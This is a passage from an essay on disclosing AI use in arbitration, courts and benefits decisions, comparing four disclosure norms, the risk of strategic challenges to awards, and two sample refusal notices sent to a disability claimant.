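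The judgment does not ban the use of AI. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use clerks, research assistants and citation tools as long as they remain responsible for the reasons, and he wrote that minor uses of AI might not justify annulment. Santé Québec had relied on cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. The federal court had refused to intervene in those cases because the evidence showed that the officer, not the software, had decided. Sheehan also quoted an earlier ruling that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it, and an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft loses that check.

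False citations are weaker evidence of delegated judgement than they seem. The arbitrator heard the parties for half a day, and he may have decided that the deadline was binding before he asked a chatbot for support. The citations show only that he didn't check them. The ruling is easier to justify on its narrower ground, that he might have changed his mind if he had looked at the law properly.

The method also catches only careless delegation. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asked how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without glaring errors. If the same arbitrator had signed an AI draft with genuine citations and never opened the file, the losing party would have had nothing to show a court. American courts may be harder to persuade even when an award contains errors, because federal law allows them to annul awards only for a few reasons, and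 Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough.

### Four rules for disclosure

Existing disclosure rules follow one or more of four norms. The first requires no disclosure if a human takes responsibility for the decision. The second requires deciders to disclose any use of AI, the third any use that affected the outcome, and the fourth what the human did. The table shows what Ruth would learn about her refusal under each norm.

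| Arrangement | Nothing if a human takes responsibility | Any use | Use that affected the outcome | What the human did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Software decided | AI used | AI used | Nobody opened the file |
| Messenger | Software decided | AI used | AI used | The caller can't change the result |
| Nominal reviewer | Nothing | AI used | AI used | Forty seconds, no medical evidence read |
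| Real reviewer | Nothing | AI used | Arguably nothing | An hour, including a call to the surgeon |
| Official with machine advice | Nothing | AI used | Depends on what he thinks swayed him | Read the file and weighed the score |

One option is to disclose nothing if a human takes responsibility for the decision. This fits the English judges' guidance, and the AI Act has a similar rule for publishers, who need not label an AI-written text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The option avoids the disclosure penalty and gives losing parties no pretext for a challenge. It works best where others can check the signer's work, as in a court with lawyers on both sides, published reasons and an appeal. The Quebec arbitrator took responsibility by signing his award, and only his opponents' research revealed how little that meant. Ruth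 has no lawyer to do such research, and she will probably assume that a person wrote her letter.

The simplest rule is to disclose any use of AI, and California has chosen it for lawyers, but it becomes nearly useless as AI spreads. Suppose software helps with 95 of every 100 decisions at an agency but makes only 10 of them. From a claimant's point of view, reading "we used AI" raises the chance that software decided her case only from 10 percent to 10.5 percent (10 in 95). The notice makes her letter longer and gives her almost no new information. The disclosure penalty would also fall on agencies that use AI only for proofreading.

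A rule that required disclosure only of uses that affected the outcome would exempt spelling checkers, but deciders often can't tell whether a use did. The Dane County judges would have made many of the same decisions without the formula's recommendation, and no individual judge could know which cases were different. A reviewer who has to admit that the machine swayed her also has a strong motive to believe that it didn't. A better rule would depend on the machine's task. The agency would disclose whenever the decider saw an estimate, a recommendation, a summary of the evidence or a draft before deciding. It could check this in software logs instead of asking the decider what influenced her.

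Ruth most needs to know whether someone really reviewed her case or did so in name only, and she can learn that only from a disclosure of what the reviewer did. Nobody has tested such a notice on people who have lost a real claim. An official could also game the rule by leaving a file open on her screen for an hour while she does something else. A list of what she read and whom she called is harder to fake than a number of minutes, and an auditor can check it against the logs.

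A stronger objection from judges is that their deliberations are confidential. Sheehan relied on the same duty when he held that arbitrators must not hand their decisions to others. But a judge can state that she read the exhibits and wrote the reasons herself without revealing how she weighed the exhibits.

### Strategic challenges

Every disclosure also gives the losing side something it can use to challenge the decision. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that practitioners link AI to an increase in challenges to awards. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* warns users of the AI Arbitrator that a party may allege the tribunal exceeded its powers by using it.

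Suppose a company loses a claim worth $1,225,000. It thinks a challenge has a 5 percent chance of annulling the award, and that a new arbitrator would then find in its favour 40 percent of the time. The challenge is worth

0.05 × 0.4 × $1,225,000 = $24,500

to the company, so it pays to bring one that costs less than that. If a sentence about AI in the award raises the chance of annulment to 10 percent, the company can spend up to $49,000. A rule that requires arbitrators to disclose AI use only in the final award would therefore encourage challenges by parties who would have had no objection if they had won.

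Early disclosure mostly solves this problem. Under the model law on which many countries base their arbitration statutes, a party that knows of a breach of the agreed procedure and carries on without objecting loses the right to object later. If an arbitrator explains what the software will do before the case starts, the parties can object before they know who will win. The opt-in to the AI Arbitrator serves this purpose well, but it would be better if each award also listed the documents the arbitrator had read and the parts of the draft he had changed. That disclosure has to come at the end and would prompt some challenges, but only to awards that the arbitrator hardly examined, and courts ought to hear those.

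Strategic challenges are much less of a worry in a benefits office. Ruth gains nothing by delay, because she has no money until she wins, and reviewing her file again takes the agency about an hour. The agency should therefore tell each claimant what the software did and what the official checked. Courts have less need to tell every litigant this much, since judges already publish reasons and hear from both sides, but they should disclose when software assessed the evidence or drafted the ruling. They should also keep an automatic record, as Brazil does, because nobody can check whether judges' disclosures are true without one.

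### Two notices for one refusal

Ruth's agency might send her this:

> Your claim for disability benefit was unsuccessful. We assessed it using digital tools and human expertise, in line with the applicable regulations. A member of our team reviewed the outcome. If you disagree, you may have a right to appeal. You can find more information on our website.

Every sentence is true of the nominal reviewer, and the notice would satisfy a rule that required the agency to disclose any use of AI. Ruth would probably conclude that an official had weighed her evidence with some help from a computer. The same agency could send this instead:

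> We have refused your claim for disability benefit. Software compared your form with past claims and estimated a 38 percent chance that you meet the legal test. We refuse claims below 50 percent. The software does not consider scans, including yours. An official spent about forty seconds checking that your name and claim number matched the file. She had the power to grant your claim, but she did not read your medical evidence. We are responsible for this decision, including any mistake the software made. If you think we are wrong, you can write to us or ring us by 15 January. A different official will read everything you have sent, without seeing the software's estimate, and can grant your claim. This is free and you do not need a lawyer. It will help to explain how your injury stops you from working and to mention your scan.

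If a real reviewer had handled the claim, the middle paragraph would instead explain that an official spent about an hour on the file, phoned Ruth's surgeon about the scan, and still refused the claim because, for example, the surgeon expected Ruth to manage seated work. Ruth would then have something specific to dispute, or a reason to accept that an appeal would fail.

The specific notice also keeps Ruth from drawing the wrong conclusion from an official's signature. It leaves out how often the software is wrong, but an agency that regularly re-examines a random sample of refusals could add that figure. Ruth could then judge the 38 percent for herself.

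A manager who cared only about satisfaction scores would choose the vague notice. Its empty phrase about "applicable regulations" would probably raise scores, as a similar phrase did in the German experiment, while a frank sentence about forty seconds would very likely lower them. The agency would be embarrassed to send the frank notice, and the easiest way to avoid that is to have somebody read the medical evidence.

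Being candid also takes up the agency's time. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and the specific notice prompts 150 more appeals, each of which takes an official an hour. If the people who respond are typical of everyone refused, 30 of them have good claims, and each correction takes five hours. The agency could do as well by re-examining 150 refusals at random. The notice is a better use of the time only if people with good claims are more likely to respond to it. The sentence about scans should help with that, since it is most useful to people with evidence the software ignored. If 60 of the 150 appeals came from people with good claims, each correction would take two and a half hours. A vague notice gives no such hint, and the people who appeal after reading it may simply be those used to arguing with offices.
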